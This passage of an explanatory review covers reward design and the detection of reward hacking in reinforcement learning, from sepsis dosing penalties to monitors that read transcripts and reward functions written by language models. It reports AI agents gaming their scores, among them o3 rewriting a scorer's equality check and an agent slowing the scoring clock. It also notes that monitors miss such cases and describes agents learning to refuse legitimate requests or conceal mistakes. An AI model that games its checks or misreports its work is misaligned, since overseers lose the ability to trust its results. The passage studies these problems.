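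The team then tested an existing type of reinforcement-learning model on the records of 2,160 patients. The model's reward covered survival and two measures of the patient's condition, but not jumps in dose. They counted the patients whose dose changed by more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute in one step, which in this model meant going from no drug to the highest dose level or the reverse.

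| Who chose the doses | Patients with a sudden jump |
|---|---|
| Clinicians | 60 (3%) |
| Original model | 756 (35%) |
| Modified model | 170 (8%) |

Jia and colleagues modified the model by adding the change from the previous dose to its inputs and penalising large jumps. They put this penalty in the loss function, the measure of error that training minimises by adjusting the model's neural network, and left the reward function unchanged. Since they made both changes together, the results don't show how much the penalty contributed. The team considered 8% close enough to clinical practice, although it is nearly three times the clinicians' rate.

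A second project put the penalties in the reward itself. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, worked on the AI Clinician, a sepsis program that Imperial researchers had published in 2018. Its reward depended only on whether the patient was alive after 90 days. According to the University of York's *Rewards and reprimands* (2022), Jia had noticed that no fixed rule stopped the program from making obviously dangerous choices. Clinicians helped to define four of them:

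- giving no vasopressor and little or no fluid to a patient with low blood pressure
- giving the maximum dose of vasopressor to a patient with high blood pressure
- giving no fluid to a patient with low blood pressure and low pressure in the central veins, which suggests a lack of fluid
- giving the maximum dose of fluid to a patient with normal blood pressure who has probably had too much already

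The program learned from hospital records of clinicians' decisions. Festor and colleagues subtracted 30 points from the reward wherever a recorded decision matched one of the four descriptions, then trained the program again. They chose 30 by trial and error because it was the smallest penalty that changed the recommendations.

| Who made the decisions | Unsafe decisions, out of 984,269 |
|---|---|
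| Clinicians | 21,489 |
| Original AI Clinician | 20,079 |
| Modified AI Clinician | 18,929 |

The modified program made 12% fewer unsafe decisions than the clinicians, but only about 6% fewer than the original program, which is a small effect for a penalty aimed at these decisions. Part of the reason may be how the program represents patients. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations* describes how the AI Clinician sorts patients into 750 groups before suggesting a dose. If one group contains patients on both sides of a blood-pressure limit, a penalty cannot make the program treat them differently.

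The modified program recommended low doses of vasopressor more often, perhaps to treat low blood pressure that the original had left untreated. Its estimated return was 90, compared with 99.5 for the original and 0 for the clinicians. Festor and colleagues expected a drop because the new reward subtracts penalties that the old one did not, so the lower return doesn't show whether patients would do worse. Both programs' returns were estimated from old records because neither program treated anyone in the study.

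Some decisions the researchers labelled unsafe may have been right. Doctors sometimes leave low blood pressure untreated in a patient close to death, and some patients with bleeding around the brain need unusually high blood pressure. The records do not always show these reasons, so the penalty may discourage good treatment. The researchers also did not test whether avoiding the four kinds of decision improves patients' chances.

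Hazard analysis can find dangers outside the reward function, such as a nurse's arithmetic error, which no change to the reward would prevent. However, the analysis depends on what its participants know and think of. Festor and colleagues acknowledged that their four descriptions left out other hazards, including giving rapid doses of fluid to patients with heart failure.

*Reinforcement Learning for Intraoperative Hypotension Management* (2026) gives 15 points if a patient has no acute kidney injury within three days of surgery and −15 otherwise. It also subtracts 1.75 points for each step at which blood pressure is too low. Without discounting, 18 steps at low pressure lower the total reward by 31.5 points, which is more than the 30-point difference a kidney injury makes. A surgeon could judge whether that trade-off is reasonable without seeing the program run.

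Evidence from real treatment is still limited. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a 2026 review, concludes that most evidence on AI-guided fluid treatment comes from past records. According to the review, it is appropriate for programs to advise clinicians at this stage, but stronger evidence is needed before any program acts unsupervised.

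### Searching for situations that expose a fault

A designer can know every relevant hazard and still fail to imagine the situation in which the reward handles it badly. He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, built a program that looks for such situations in a simulator. It extends inverse reward design by also choosing which situation the designer should look at next. The process has four steps:

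1. The designer writes a reward that produces good behaviour in a few simulated situations.
2. The program estimates which other rewards the designer might have meant.
3. The program generates new situations and proposes the one in which the designer's response should reveal most about the intended reward.
4. The designer watches what the robot would do there and revises the reward. The process then returns to step 2.

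Step 2 assumes that designers tend to choose rewards that work well in the situations in front of them. If the true reward is w\*, the probability that the designer writes the reward w is

P(w | w\*) ∝ exp(β × score under w\* of the behaviour that w produces)

where the score is the total over those situations and β expresses how reliable the designer is. Bayes' rule then turns this into a probability for each candidate w\*, given the reward that the designer wrote. A candidate is more plausible if the robot's current behaviour also scores well under it.

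This can reveal a fault in the hospital robot's reward. In the first building, every collision penalty above 100 sends the robot along the safe route, so tests there cannot show whether a designer who wrote 200 should have written 400. In the second building, where the safe route takes 20 minutes, a penalty of 200 sends the robot through the busy corridor, but a penalty of 400 keeps it on the safe route. Because the plausible rewards lead to different routes there, the program would propose the second building, and the designer would see the robot enter the corridor before it had hit anyone.

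He and Dragan measured this disagreement by how much the designer's next answer was expected to reduce uncertainty about the true reward. In their experiments, the program kept 500 candidate rewards and compared 64 randomly chosen situations before each proposal.

The researchers tested the program on a simulated car that had to merge into the left lane of a three-lane road, past two other vehicles and two traffic cones. The reward was a weighted sum of six quantities, such as speed and distance from other vehicles. In the first experiment, the researchers fixed a true reward and simulated the designer's answers. They compared the situations the program proposed with random ones and with ones that looked difficult because the vehicles and cones were close to the car.

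The program's proposals led to better driving in new situations than either alternative, as measured by the true reward. Some of the useful situations looked easy, including one where the car crashed on a road with only two other vehicles.

In the second experiment, 14 robotics experts from the researchers' own institution each designed rewards over four rounds. There was no true reward to compare against, so He and Dragan counted how often the car broke any of seven rules, including rules against collisions, speeding and leaving the road. Rewards designed with the program's proposals led to the fewest violations on average.

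The experts also rated how badly the car behaved in each proposed situation. In some of the situations with the worst ratings, the car broke none of the seven rules. In several of these, it narrowly missed another vehicle. A search for rule violations alone would not have found these near misses, although they are clearly risky.

The tests were small and covered one simplified task. The other vehicles drove at constant speed, so the tests could not expose a reward that fails when drivers react to the car. The method also needs a simulator that can produce the situations the robot will meet in use, because the program cannot propose a situation the simulator never generates, such as a child running into the road.

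Another limit is the computation and human effort required. With 500 candidate rewards and 64 situations, the program must plan the car's behaviour 32,000 times for each proposal. This took only about four minutes because the simulated car was simple enough for the program to plan many drives at once. The same search would be impractical for an agent that must be retrained for every candidate reward, a problem He and Dragan left open. A person also has to judge every proposal and write every revision, though other methods automate the revision too.

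The search is weakest at finding harms that the reward does not measure. If none of the candidate rewards includes a term for blocking a fire door, they will never rank the hospital robot's parking spots differently, and nothing will lead the program to propose a situation with a fire door in it. A designer who happens to notice the problem can add the missing term, and later searches will include it.

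## How are undesirable behaviours found by watching the agent?

Some behaviour that nobody predicted shows up only when the agent runs in a simulator, a test or in deployment. A person can step in when an action looks dangerous, a program can check each action against written rules, and a language model can read the record of a finished run. Designers can also learn from what careful people avoid when they do the same job. All these methods can supply evidence for a penalty, but they make mistakes, and when harm is rare most alarms may be false.

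### Human interventions

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested whether a person could stop an agent from causing even one catastrophe while it learned. One of the researchers watched the agent play an Atari game that was slowed down enough for a person to react. Whenever the agent chose a catastrophic action, the researcher replaced it with a safe one and penalised the agent.

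After about 4.5 hours, the researchers used the record of blocked and allowed actions to train a neural network, the Blocker, to make the same decisions. The Blocker then oversaw the agent for another 12 to 24 hours at full speed. The researchers set its threshold low so that it would miss as few catastrophes as possible, although this meant blocking some harmless actions.

Nothing in an Atari game is really catastrophic, so they picked one outcome in each game to count as a catastrophe.

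| Game | Catastrophe | Result with the Blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes close to the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | None |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on the first level | 0.0001 deaths per frame, against 0.005 without oversight |

Road Runner was harder because the agent could raise its score by dying at the right moment. It then replayed part of the first level, where it scored more than on the second. An early Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to wait in the top right corner of the screen for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker probably missed this because the position looked unlike the others. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the training data, and the retrained Blocker cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

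Saunders and colleagues also trained agents that were penalised but never blocked. These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents with no oversight, but they never stopped causing them entirely, even in Pong, where the penalty was larger than anything the agent could earn in a whole run. The researchers found that as the agents kept learning, they forgot what they had learned about the penalty and had to cause more catastrophes to learn it again. The Blocker therefore has to stay on after training, like Alshiekh and colleagues' shield.

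The main obstacle is the cost of human attention, which the researchers estimated as

human time = time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

Finding an agent's remaining faults by watching it takes longer the better the agent already behaves. In Pong, the overseer took 0.8 seconds per observation, and the Blocker needed about 120 examples of attempted catastrophes. While the agent was a beginner, one observation in 166 was an attempt, so collecting the examples comes to roughly 4.4 hours. Once it had learned to avoid catastrophes, only about one observation in 100,000 was an attempt, and collecting 120 would take about 110 days.

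The experiment also used only catastrophes that the overseer could prevent at the last moment. A nurse watching a hospital robot could not prevent an accident at the last moment if the robot was already moving too fast to stop.

Frye and Feige (2019), in *Parenting*, reduced the need to watch the agent by having it ask for help in unfamiliar surroundings. When it asks, it proposes two actions and waits for its human trainer, the "parent", to choose one, accept either or reject both. The probability that it asks is pᶠ, where f is the number of times it has already asked in the same surroundings. With p at 0.5, it always asks the first time, but only half the time after one question and a quarter of the time after two. With p at 0.99, it still asks about 90% of the time after ten questions.

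The agent also records clips of its behaviour, which the parent later compares in pairs. The clips get longer as the agent improves, so the parent can approve a move whose benefit appears only several steps later. Frye and Feige tested the method in a small grid with water that the agent had to avoid, and averaged the results over 1,000 trials.

| Training method | Falls into the water before learning the best policy | Questions to the parent |
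|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 2,300 | 0 |
| Comparing clips only | 47 | 51 |
| Clips and requests for help, p = 0.5 | 15 | 31 |
| Clips and requests for help, p = 0.99 | 0.6 | 49 |

The parent in these tests was a program that always answered correctly, so the figures show what the method can do with a perfect supervisor in a very simple world. Research with physical robots has continued, for example in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (2025).

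Frye and Feige trained the policy directly to predict which action the parent would prefer, rather than turning the parent's answers into penalties, because a reward inferred from comparisons can go wrong. Comparing clips of equal length can't show whether the agent should lose a point for each step, yet that penalty can determine which policy is best. In their example, an agent gains 1 point for reaching a goal and loses 1 for irreversible damage. A damaging route of five steps scores 0 and a safe route of seven steps scores 1. If the agent also loses a point for each step, the scores become −5 and −6, so the damaging route scores higher. A designer who wants to infer a penalty from such comparisons has to decide separately how much to penalise each step.

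### What careful people never do

Many workplaces already have records of careful people doing the job. *Inverse constrained reinforcement learning* uses such records to infer the unwritten limits that experts follow (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024, *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*). The method assumes that the designer knows the task reward. If experts keep passing up behaviour that would earn more reward, they are probably respecting a limit that the reward leaves out.

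A common model of the experts is

P(run) ∝ exp(return of the run) × φ(run)

where φ is 1 if the run is allowed and 0 if it is forbidden. Experts in this model favour runs with high returns but never choose a forbidden one. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes how to estimate φ. A neural network that gives values between 0 and 1 takes its place, and training adjusts the network until the experts' recorded runs are as probable as possible.

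Suppose the hospital's porters deliver medicines on the same two routes as the robot. The short route through the busy corridor scores 6 and the long one scores 1, before any collision penalty. If both were allowed, a porter would take the long route with probability e¹ / (e¹ + e⁶), or about 0.67%. If the corridor were forbidden, the probability would be 100%, about 149 times as high. Real porters choose the higher-scoring route less consistently than in this calculation, so each trip by the long route is weaker evidence that the corridor is forbidden, but a month of trips could still be convincing.

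A designer can learn little from the records about things the porters had no reason to try. For example, a third route that took 30 minutes and ran through an isolation ward would score −20, so porters would avoid it whether or not it was forbidden. The designer couldn't tell from their records whether the robot may use it when the other routes are closed. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed estimating a probability for each candidate constraint instead of settling on one. A designer could then see which limits are still uncertain.

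The inference also fails if the assumed reward is wrong. If porters take a long route because it passes the canteen, the method would forbid the shorter corridor even though it is harmless. Much of the testing has also been artificial. For their benchmark, Liu, Luo and colleagues chose the constraints themselves and trained agents to act as the experts. Recovering constraints from these agents is easier than recovering them from the habits of real staff.

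Once the designer has an estimate of φ, the constraint that marks certain runs as forbidden, someone who knows the ward should check it. The designer can then either subtract points from the reward for forbidden runs or make the constraint a hard limit.

### Rules checked by a program

When people can describe a danger exactly, a program can check every action against the description. A rule for the hospital robot might forbid moving faster than half a metre per second within two metres of a person. Rules for a coding agent might forbid writing outside the project folder or changing the tests that score its work. Each violation then subtracts a fixed number of points. Festor and colleagues penalised four kinds of unsafe sepsis treatment this way.

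Such checks take little compute and are consistent, and anyone who disagrees with a rule can read it. But a rule catches only the conduct it describes, so the seven rules in He and Dragan's driving tests failed to flag some near misses. Without context, a rule against changing software tests will also flag an agent whose user asked it to repair a faulty one, so the program needs information about what the user authorised.

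Checking a claimed result can be easier than listing forbidden actions. If an agent reports that its program runs ten times faster, another computer can time the program with a clock the agent cannot alter. This catches a false claim however the agent produced it, but it won't reveal other damage the agent did while working.

### Models that read transcripts

A transcript records what a language-model agent wrote, which commands it ran and what those commands returned. Transcripts are often too long for people to read in bulk, so laboratories use other language models to search them for misconduct.

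METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) reports reward hacking found in tests of OpenAI's o3. On HCAST, a large set of software tasks, o3 attempted reward hacking in 0.7% of runs. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, reward hacking was more than 43 times as common, and on one task it eventually occurred in every run. METR suggested that o3 hacked more on RE-Bench because the whole scoring function was visible to it there. In one case, o3 changed how the scoring program tested whether two answers were equal, so that any answer counted as correct.

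METR had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet read the HCAST transcripts and report suspicious runs. On RE-Bench, staff looked for unusually high scores. Both methods raised so many false alarms that METR used them only to choose runs for staff to review. When METR compared the two methods on runs from another model, both found the same two real cases. The transcript reader alone found two more, and the score check alone found one more. METR concluded that its counts might be significant underestimates.

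Telling o3 not to cheat made little difference on one task that METR tested. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), by MIRI, a non-profit that studies AI risk, reprints the results. o3 cheated in 80% of runs with the original instructions, 80% with "Please do not cheat" added, and between 70% and 95% with three other additions. Each version was run only 20 times, so the differences could be due to chance.

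Newer models still behave this way. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that all the frontier models tested exploited faults in their instructions or scoring. According to Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, METR has since found cheating in 16% of successful runs on its hardest tasks.

METR also found that people could not always tell whether a behaviour was reward hacking. In one task, o3 often wrote code to read the answers to a programming contest, which it wrongly assumed were available. METR counted this as reward hacking because training might have instilled the habit, but acknowledged that it might not be cheating. In another task, models used functions that the instructions had banned. METR could not tell whether they did so to raise their scores or because they had forgotten the ban, and left the task out of its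 results.

Tests of model judges show the same difficulty. In *EvilGenie* (2025), GPT-5 wrongly flagged only one run on unambiguous programming problems and missed no known case of cheating, but many judges missed cheating on a problem that contained an incorrect test. Three models in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) agreed on 90.9% of cases, but on only 57.1% of those that involved manipulating the running program. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), two judges agreed on 93.6% of runs, but each matched the human verdict in only 19 of 25 cases that people checked, most of them deliberately difficult.

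How a laboratory labels cheating can change its conclusions. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it estimated a time horizon of about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. A reward function also has to count cheating as failure or success in every run it scores.

The transcript may also lack the evidence a judge needs. In *BenchShield* (2026), a model judged 40 runs from their transcripts and was right only 36.4% of the time, worse than chance. It missed 65% of the reward hacks and flagged 62.5% of the legitimate runs. A transcript shows what the agent attempted, but not always whether the attempt affected the score. To tell, a reviewer may need the scoring code and a separate record of how the score was produced.

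METR (2025) had better results on a collection of transcripts that people had labelled. Its best monitor caught 87% of reward hacking while wrongly flagging 5% of harmless runs. METR had found many of the examples by looking for keywords and odd scores, so the collection may have favoured obvious cases. Even so, one monitor gave a suspicion score of zero to an agent that had slowed the scoring program's clock to make its work look 1,000 times faster.

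### When most flags are wrong

A detector can be accurate on each kind of run and still be wrong about most of the runs it flags. Suppose 1 run in 10,000 is harmful, and a detector catches 90% of harmful runs and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In a million runs, the results would be

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
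| Total | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 flags (about 0.9%) are correct. If the reward function penalises every flagged run, it penalises about 111 harmless runs for each harmful one.

For the same detector, the share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how common harm is (the base rate), as follows.

| Harmful runs | Share of flags that are correct | Harmless runs flagged per harmful run flagged |
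|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 111 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% | 11 |
| 1 in 100 | 48% | 1.1 |
| 1 in 10 | 91% | 0.1 |

If METR's best monitor performed equally well on o3's runs in both sets of tasks, about 11% of its flags would be correct at HCAST's rate of 0.7%, and about 88% would be correct at 43 times that rate. As *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out, benchmarks contain far more misconduct than ordinary use does, so the share of correct flags on a benchmark reveals little about the share in ordinary use.

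Penalising every flag can still teach the right behaviour, even when some flags are false. If the penalty is 10 points per flag, and a harmful run loses 9 points on average while a harmless one loses 0.1, the agent still scores better by avoiding harm. This works only if the false flags fall at random. Suppose instead that they all fall on the 2% of harmless runs in which a user asks the agent to delete old files. Those runs are then flagged about half the time, for an average penalty of 5 points per run. An agent that earns 1 point for doing the job and 0 for refusing will learn to refuse these requests.

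Randomly placed false flags still slow learning. A batch of 10,000 runs would contain about 100 false flags and, on average, one harmful run. A large penalty would then add mostly noise to training.

Designers can raise the threshold for a flag, though they will catch fewer harmful runs. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) sets the threshold separately for each judge and type of task, so that the judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless runs in a validation set. That error rate may be acceptable where reward hacking is common. If only 1 run in 10,000 is harmful, a judge that catches 90% of harmful runs at this threshold will flag about 555 harmless runs for each harmful run it catches.

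### Human review

When harm is this rare, a person should usually review a flagged run before the agent is penalised for it. The detector still helps, because a reviewer has to read about 112 flagged runs to find a harmful one, compared with about 10,000 runs chosen at random. But reviewing all 10,089 flagged runs at five minutes each would take about 840 hours.

Reviewers also have to be very accurate. If they wrongly upheld just 1% of the false flags, they would penalise about 100 harmless runs, more than the 90 harmful ones the detector caught. A second model could narrow the list first, but two models that read the same transcript are likely to make some of the same mistakes. In *BAITBENCH*, the two judges agreed on 23 of the cases that people checked, and people disagreed with both judges on five. A log of file changes or an independent measurement of the result would be a better second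 check.

Sending people more runs to review can make oversight worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who becomes less reliable as requests increase, and finds that safety peaks well before the agent refers every action to the reviewer. The paper calculated this without testing real reviewers, so it doesn't show how many requests are too many. It does support setting the detector's threshold according to how many cases people can review properly.

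Reviewing flagged runs also doesn't show which harmful runs the detector missed. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends checking a sample of unflagged cases to estimate the misses. In the example, though, only about 1 unflagged run in 99,000 is harmful, so a random sample of 1,000 has about a 1% chance of containing at least one. Designers would have to add runs they know are harmful and see how many the detector catches. METR warns that behaviour produced on purpose is often more obvious than behaviour that arises on its own.

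### Near misses

A *near miss* is an event that could easily have caused harm but did not, such as a robot stopping just short of a patient. Near misses are usually more common than accidents, so they give designers more examples to learn from. If near misses occurred in 1 run in 200, about 31% of the same detector's flags would be correct, compared with 0.9% for harm that occurs in 1 run in 10,000. This improvement depends on the detector identifying near misses as reliably as harm, which may be difficult if people disagree about how close is too close.

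In Saunders and colleagues' work, the actions the overseer blocked were also near misses. In Pong, the Blocker learned from about 120 catastrophes that the agent attempted but did not cause. Designers who want such examples can save them early in training, while the agent still makes many attempts, or look for them in a simulator.

The penalty should apply to the dangerous attempt, not the recovery. Suppose a coding agent prepares to delete a live database, notices the mistake and tells the user. If it loses 10 points only when a reviewer learns of the attempt, it scores better by keeping quiet. Using command logs as evidence instead of the agent's own report avoids that incentive, although agents can also learn to evade other kinds of monitoring.

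## How is a reward function revised once a fault is known?

Designers usually revise a reward function by training an agent on it, watching what the agent does, editing the reward and training again. Even when everyone agrees on the fault, the right edit may not be obvious. Suppose the hospital robot has no collision penalty, and staff see it take the busy corridor for 6 points when the safe route would earn 1. The designer could penalise collisions, penalise entering the corridor, or add a 6-point bonus for entering the safe route. Any of these might change the robot's route, but the robot could also learn to collect the bonus repeatedly by driving in and out of the safe route without delivering anything.

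In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) suspect that editing a reward function by hand is slow and needs expertise in reinforcement learning that many doctors or traffic engineers lack. In their method, people compare the agent's runs, and a program uses their comparisons to work out the edit. Other researchers have language models rewrite the reward.

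### Learning a correction from comparisons

Preference-Based Reward Repair, the method that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues developed, keeps the original reward and adds a learned correction g:

R_repaired(s, a, s′) = R_original(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′)

The correction is a neural network that outputs a number for each step. If the original reward is right in most situations, learning the correction may take less data than learning a new reward.

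The method also needs a *reference policy*, a second way of doing the task that designers consider safe but that need not be very good. It could follow hand-written rules or imitate a few human demonstrations. The correction starts at zero, and each round has four steps:

1. The program trains a policy on the current repaired reward.
2. It records runs of this policy and of the reference policy.
3. People see pairs of runs, one from each policy, and choose the better run in each pair.
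4. The program fits the correction to all the comparisons so far and returns to step 1.

The paper's method uses a reference policy because an agent that exploits a fault may do so in every run, so comparing its runs with one another reveals little. In one test, an agent waters tomatoes in a small grid, but the original reward function also rewards it for standing at a sprinkler that makes the tomatoes look watered. An earlier repair method compared only the trained agent's own runs, and in all of them the agent headed for the sprinkler. In the better runs it passed more tomatoes on the way, so the earlier method raised the reward for those tomatoes, and the agent never tried the rest of the grid.

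To fit the correction, the program assumes that people usually prefer the run with the higher return:

P(run 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(return 1 − return 2))

Two runs with equal returns each have a 50% chance of being chosen, while a run that leads by 2 points has an 88% chance. Many different corrections can explain the same choices, because the program can lower the return of the rejected run or raise that of the preferred one. The loss function, which training minimises, has three terms that settle this:

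L = L_pref + λ₁L₊ + λ₂L₋

- L_pref is high when the repaired reward disagrees with people's choices.
- L₊ covers the pairs that the original reward already ranked correctly. It averages the squared corrections to both runs, which discourages changes where the reward was working.
- L₋ covers the pairs that the original reward ranked wrongly. It averages the squared correction to the preferred run only.

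The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the last two terms count. Suppose a person prefers the hospital robot's safe route, which scores 1, to the busy corridor, which scores 6. The correction has to shift the difference between the two scores by 7 points to put the safe route 2 points ahead.

| Correction | L₋ for this pair |
|---|---|
| Add 7 to the safe route | 49 |
| Add 3.5 to the safe route and subtract 3.5 from the corridor | 12.25 |
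| Subtract 7 from the corridor | 0 |

All three corrections explain the person's choice equally well, so the program uses L₋ to select one. It subtracts 7 points from the corridor run, in effect learning a penalty.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues included this preference because most known cases of reward hacking come from rewards that overvalue something. Raising the reward of the preferred run is also risky because that run often comes from the reference policy. In the tomato test, the reference policy watered only three tomatoes. Without L₊ and L₋, the program assigned high rewards to whatever the reference policy did, and the agent learned to visit the same three tomatoes and ignore the others.

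The program reduces λ₁ and λ₂ as it collects more pairs that the original reward ranked correctly. The comparisons can then override the preference for penalties if the original reward was too harsh.

### The traffic example and its cost in comparisons

In Pan and colleagues' merging simulation, the reward for average speed had led self-driving cars to block the ramp. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to repair this reward by learning a correction to it. Their reference policy imitated a few demonstrations from a standard model of human driving. In each round, they recorded 19 runs of the trained policy and 19 of the reference policy, then compared each trained run with each reference run (361 pairs). The true reward was higher for shorter journeys, so runs that blocked the ramp tended to lose these comparisons, and minimising the loss moved the correction towards penalising such runs.

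The researchers tested the method on four simulations, with these numbers of comparisons.

| Simulation | Fault in the original reward | Comparisons per round | Comparisons in two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Rewards average speed instead of short journeys | 361 | 722 |
| Tomato grid | Rewards standing at the sprinkler | 361 | 722 |
| Insulin dosing | Puts the cost of treatment before the patient's health | 1,521 | 3,042 |
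| Pandemic rules | Omits political cost | 6,241 | 12,482 |

After two rounds, the method did much better on the true reward than any of its rivals in three of the four simulations. In the traffic simulation, it only matched a method that learned the whole reward from comparisons. When the researchers repeated the tests with more random starting points, traffic was again the only simulation in which it did not significantly beat every rival. The method eventually outperformed its reference policy in all four simulations.

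A program made the comparisons in these tests instead of people, using the true reward with some random errors. At one minute per comparison, two rounds would take a person about 12 hours for traffic and 208 hours for the pandemic rules. People may also make more errors than the program did. The agent did worse in the tomato test when the researchers doubled the noise, so that a pair previously judged correctly 90% of the time would be judged correctly only 75% of the time.

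The tests also assumed a single true reward. On a real road, a commuter waiting on the ramp and a driver already on the highway might disagree about which run was better, so the designers would have to decide whose comparisons to use.

### What a learned correction can miss

A learned correction can penalise something that the original formula omits. In the pandemic simulation, it made up for a missing political cost, which changing the existing weights could not have added directly. But the correction only works if the state contains the relevant information. If the hospital robot's sensors cannot distinguish a fire door from a wall, the correction cannot penalise parking across fire doors in particular.

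The correction is also hard to interpret because it is a neural network. Ward staff can understand and dispute a rule that subtracts 200 points for a collision, but they cannot easily tell what the network penalises and would have to judge it by the behaviour it produces.

The method can also stop too soon. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues proved that once a round leaves the trained policy unchanged, that policy is at least as good as the reference policy, assuming, among other things, that people judge every pair without error. But a better policy may still exist. Suppose people prefer the hospital robot's safe route to the behaviour of a slow reference robot that waits for an escort. Their comparisons now agree with the reward, so the program will probably leave it unchanged, even if a third route would be faster and just as safe.

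A repaired reward can fail again if an agent trains on it for longer than the agents used during the repair did. In the insulin simulation, new agents did well when they trained for the same length of time, but much longer training eventually made them worse. The researchers suggest keeping the training length the same. A designer who needs more training would have to compare runs again afterwards.

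The original reward must also contain some useful information. In the tomato test, the method failed to recover good behaviour when a random neural network replaced the original reward.

### Language models that rewrite rewards

A language model can do much of the revision. It reads a description of the task, and often the simulator's source code, then writes several reward functions as short programs. The system trains a policy on each, scores the results and gives the model feedback for the next round. One method, Eureka, wrote eight rewards for a simulated robot that had to press a button. The resulting policies had success rates ranging from 0% to 89%. Eureka kept the best reward and showed the model how each part of it had changed during training, to guide the next revision.

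*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* introduced the BIRD benchmark in October 2026 to test which versions of this loop work. The paper implemented 14 published methods in one program and compared six of them on 21 simulated robot tasks. Within each group of tasks, every method used the same training set-up. Most methods wrote eight rewards in each of five rounds and trained one policy on each reward, for a total of 40 policies per search.

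In BIRD's comparison, a method called REvolve did best on three of the four groups of tasks, and no other method was consistently better than the rest. REvolve can use people's preferences between videos, but BIRD tested a version that used the benchmark's scores instead, so the comparison gives little evidence of how much human feedback would help.

The researchers also tested 30 separate design choices, such as putting advice on reward design into the prompt. Only four clearly helped:

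- giving the language model a history of four turns
- summarising the feedback it receives
- scoring each policy by whether it completes the task
- keeping the version of each policy that earned the highest return under its own reward during training

Many of the other choices had small or uncertain effects, including several the researchers had proposed themselves. The researchers then made a series of small changes to one existing method and, after trying 24 configurations, found one that clearly outperformed the original. A version that ranked candidates by the benchmark's own rewards performed even better.

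Further rounds of revision helped less and less. The researchers think this is because most of the rewards were weighted sums, and the language model mainly adjusted the weights. Changing the weights would not have fixed most of the harmful faults that Pan and colleagues found.

The revised rewards did not generally become more like the ones that came with the benchmarks. The researchers followed four methods over five rounds on one group of ten tasks. Across the 40 combinations of method and task, the distance between the revised reward and the benchmark's fell significantly in one and rose significantly in ten. Better scores are therefore weak evidence that a revised reward has moved closer to the one a designer wrote. The revisions may still be good, because a reward can differ from the benchmark's and produce a good policy.

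### High scores for harmful behaviour

In one of the BIRD tasks, a simulated robot scratches an itch on a patient's arm. A policy trained on an automatically designed reward earned at least 75% of the score available under the benchmark's own reward, but at one point it pressed the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* notes that this would be enough to cause severe pain. The policy scored poorly on the benchmark's separate measure of human preferences.

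The benchmark's reward already includes terms for contact force. The fault may arise because the score adds up rewards over 1,000 steps, so a brief, dangerous push would lower the total only slightly compared with what long periods of good contact add. A designer could add a separate penalty for any step on which the force exceeds a safe limit. Reporting the highest force in each run alongside the total score would also make the fault easier to notice.

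Two of the researchers then watched 257 clips of trained policies from 22 tasks, without knowing which method had produced each clip. They rated how fully each policy completed its task and, for most clips, how natural its behaviour looked. The table shows how closely their completion ratings followed the benchmark scores. A value of 1 would mean that both ranked the clips in the same order, and 0 would mean no relation.

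| Group of tasks | Clips | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-World, simple manipulation | 79 | 0.78 |
| MuJoCo, mostly simple movement | 41 | 0.57 |
| Assistax, care for a patient | 70 | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench, walking and crawling | 67 | 0.26 |

The raters' scores agreed only weakly with the benchmark's in the patient-care tasks, where a mistake could hurt someone. This was partly because a video often doesn't show whether a tool is touching the patient or how hard it is pressing. The raters gave these clips higher completion scores than the benchmark did. People who compare runs for a repair method would face the same difficulty, as would a language model that judges videos, so both need force readings as well as video.

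On the walking and crawling tasks, the benchmark's reward was more clearly at fault. Nine of the 67 clips earned more than 75% of the available reward, and the raters found all nine unnatural. The researchers also wrote simple programs that made the agent hop backwards or rock in place, and these earned similar rewards. A robot that flails its limbs would be dangerous in a corridor with people, though unnatural movement isn't always risky.

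The study is too small to show how often such faults occur. Both raters had helped write the paper and knew its purpose, and only 24 clips have completion ratings from both. Those ratings agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.83, but their naturalness ratings had a correlation of only 0.54. The study is better evidence that an agent can score highly and still behave unacceptably, because a single push of 3 kilonewtons is enough to show that.

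### Changing the set-up during training

The methods described so far revise the reward after a policy has finished training. Designers can also change the reward during training, which saves them from starting again but makes it harder to tell what caused a change in behaviour.

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EAU*, had a coding agent revise the rewards while it supervised the training of a smaller language model that had to work with simulated users. The agent read the transcripts, rewards and training statistics. It could repair faulty code or change the simulated users, the rewards and some training settings without stopping the run.

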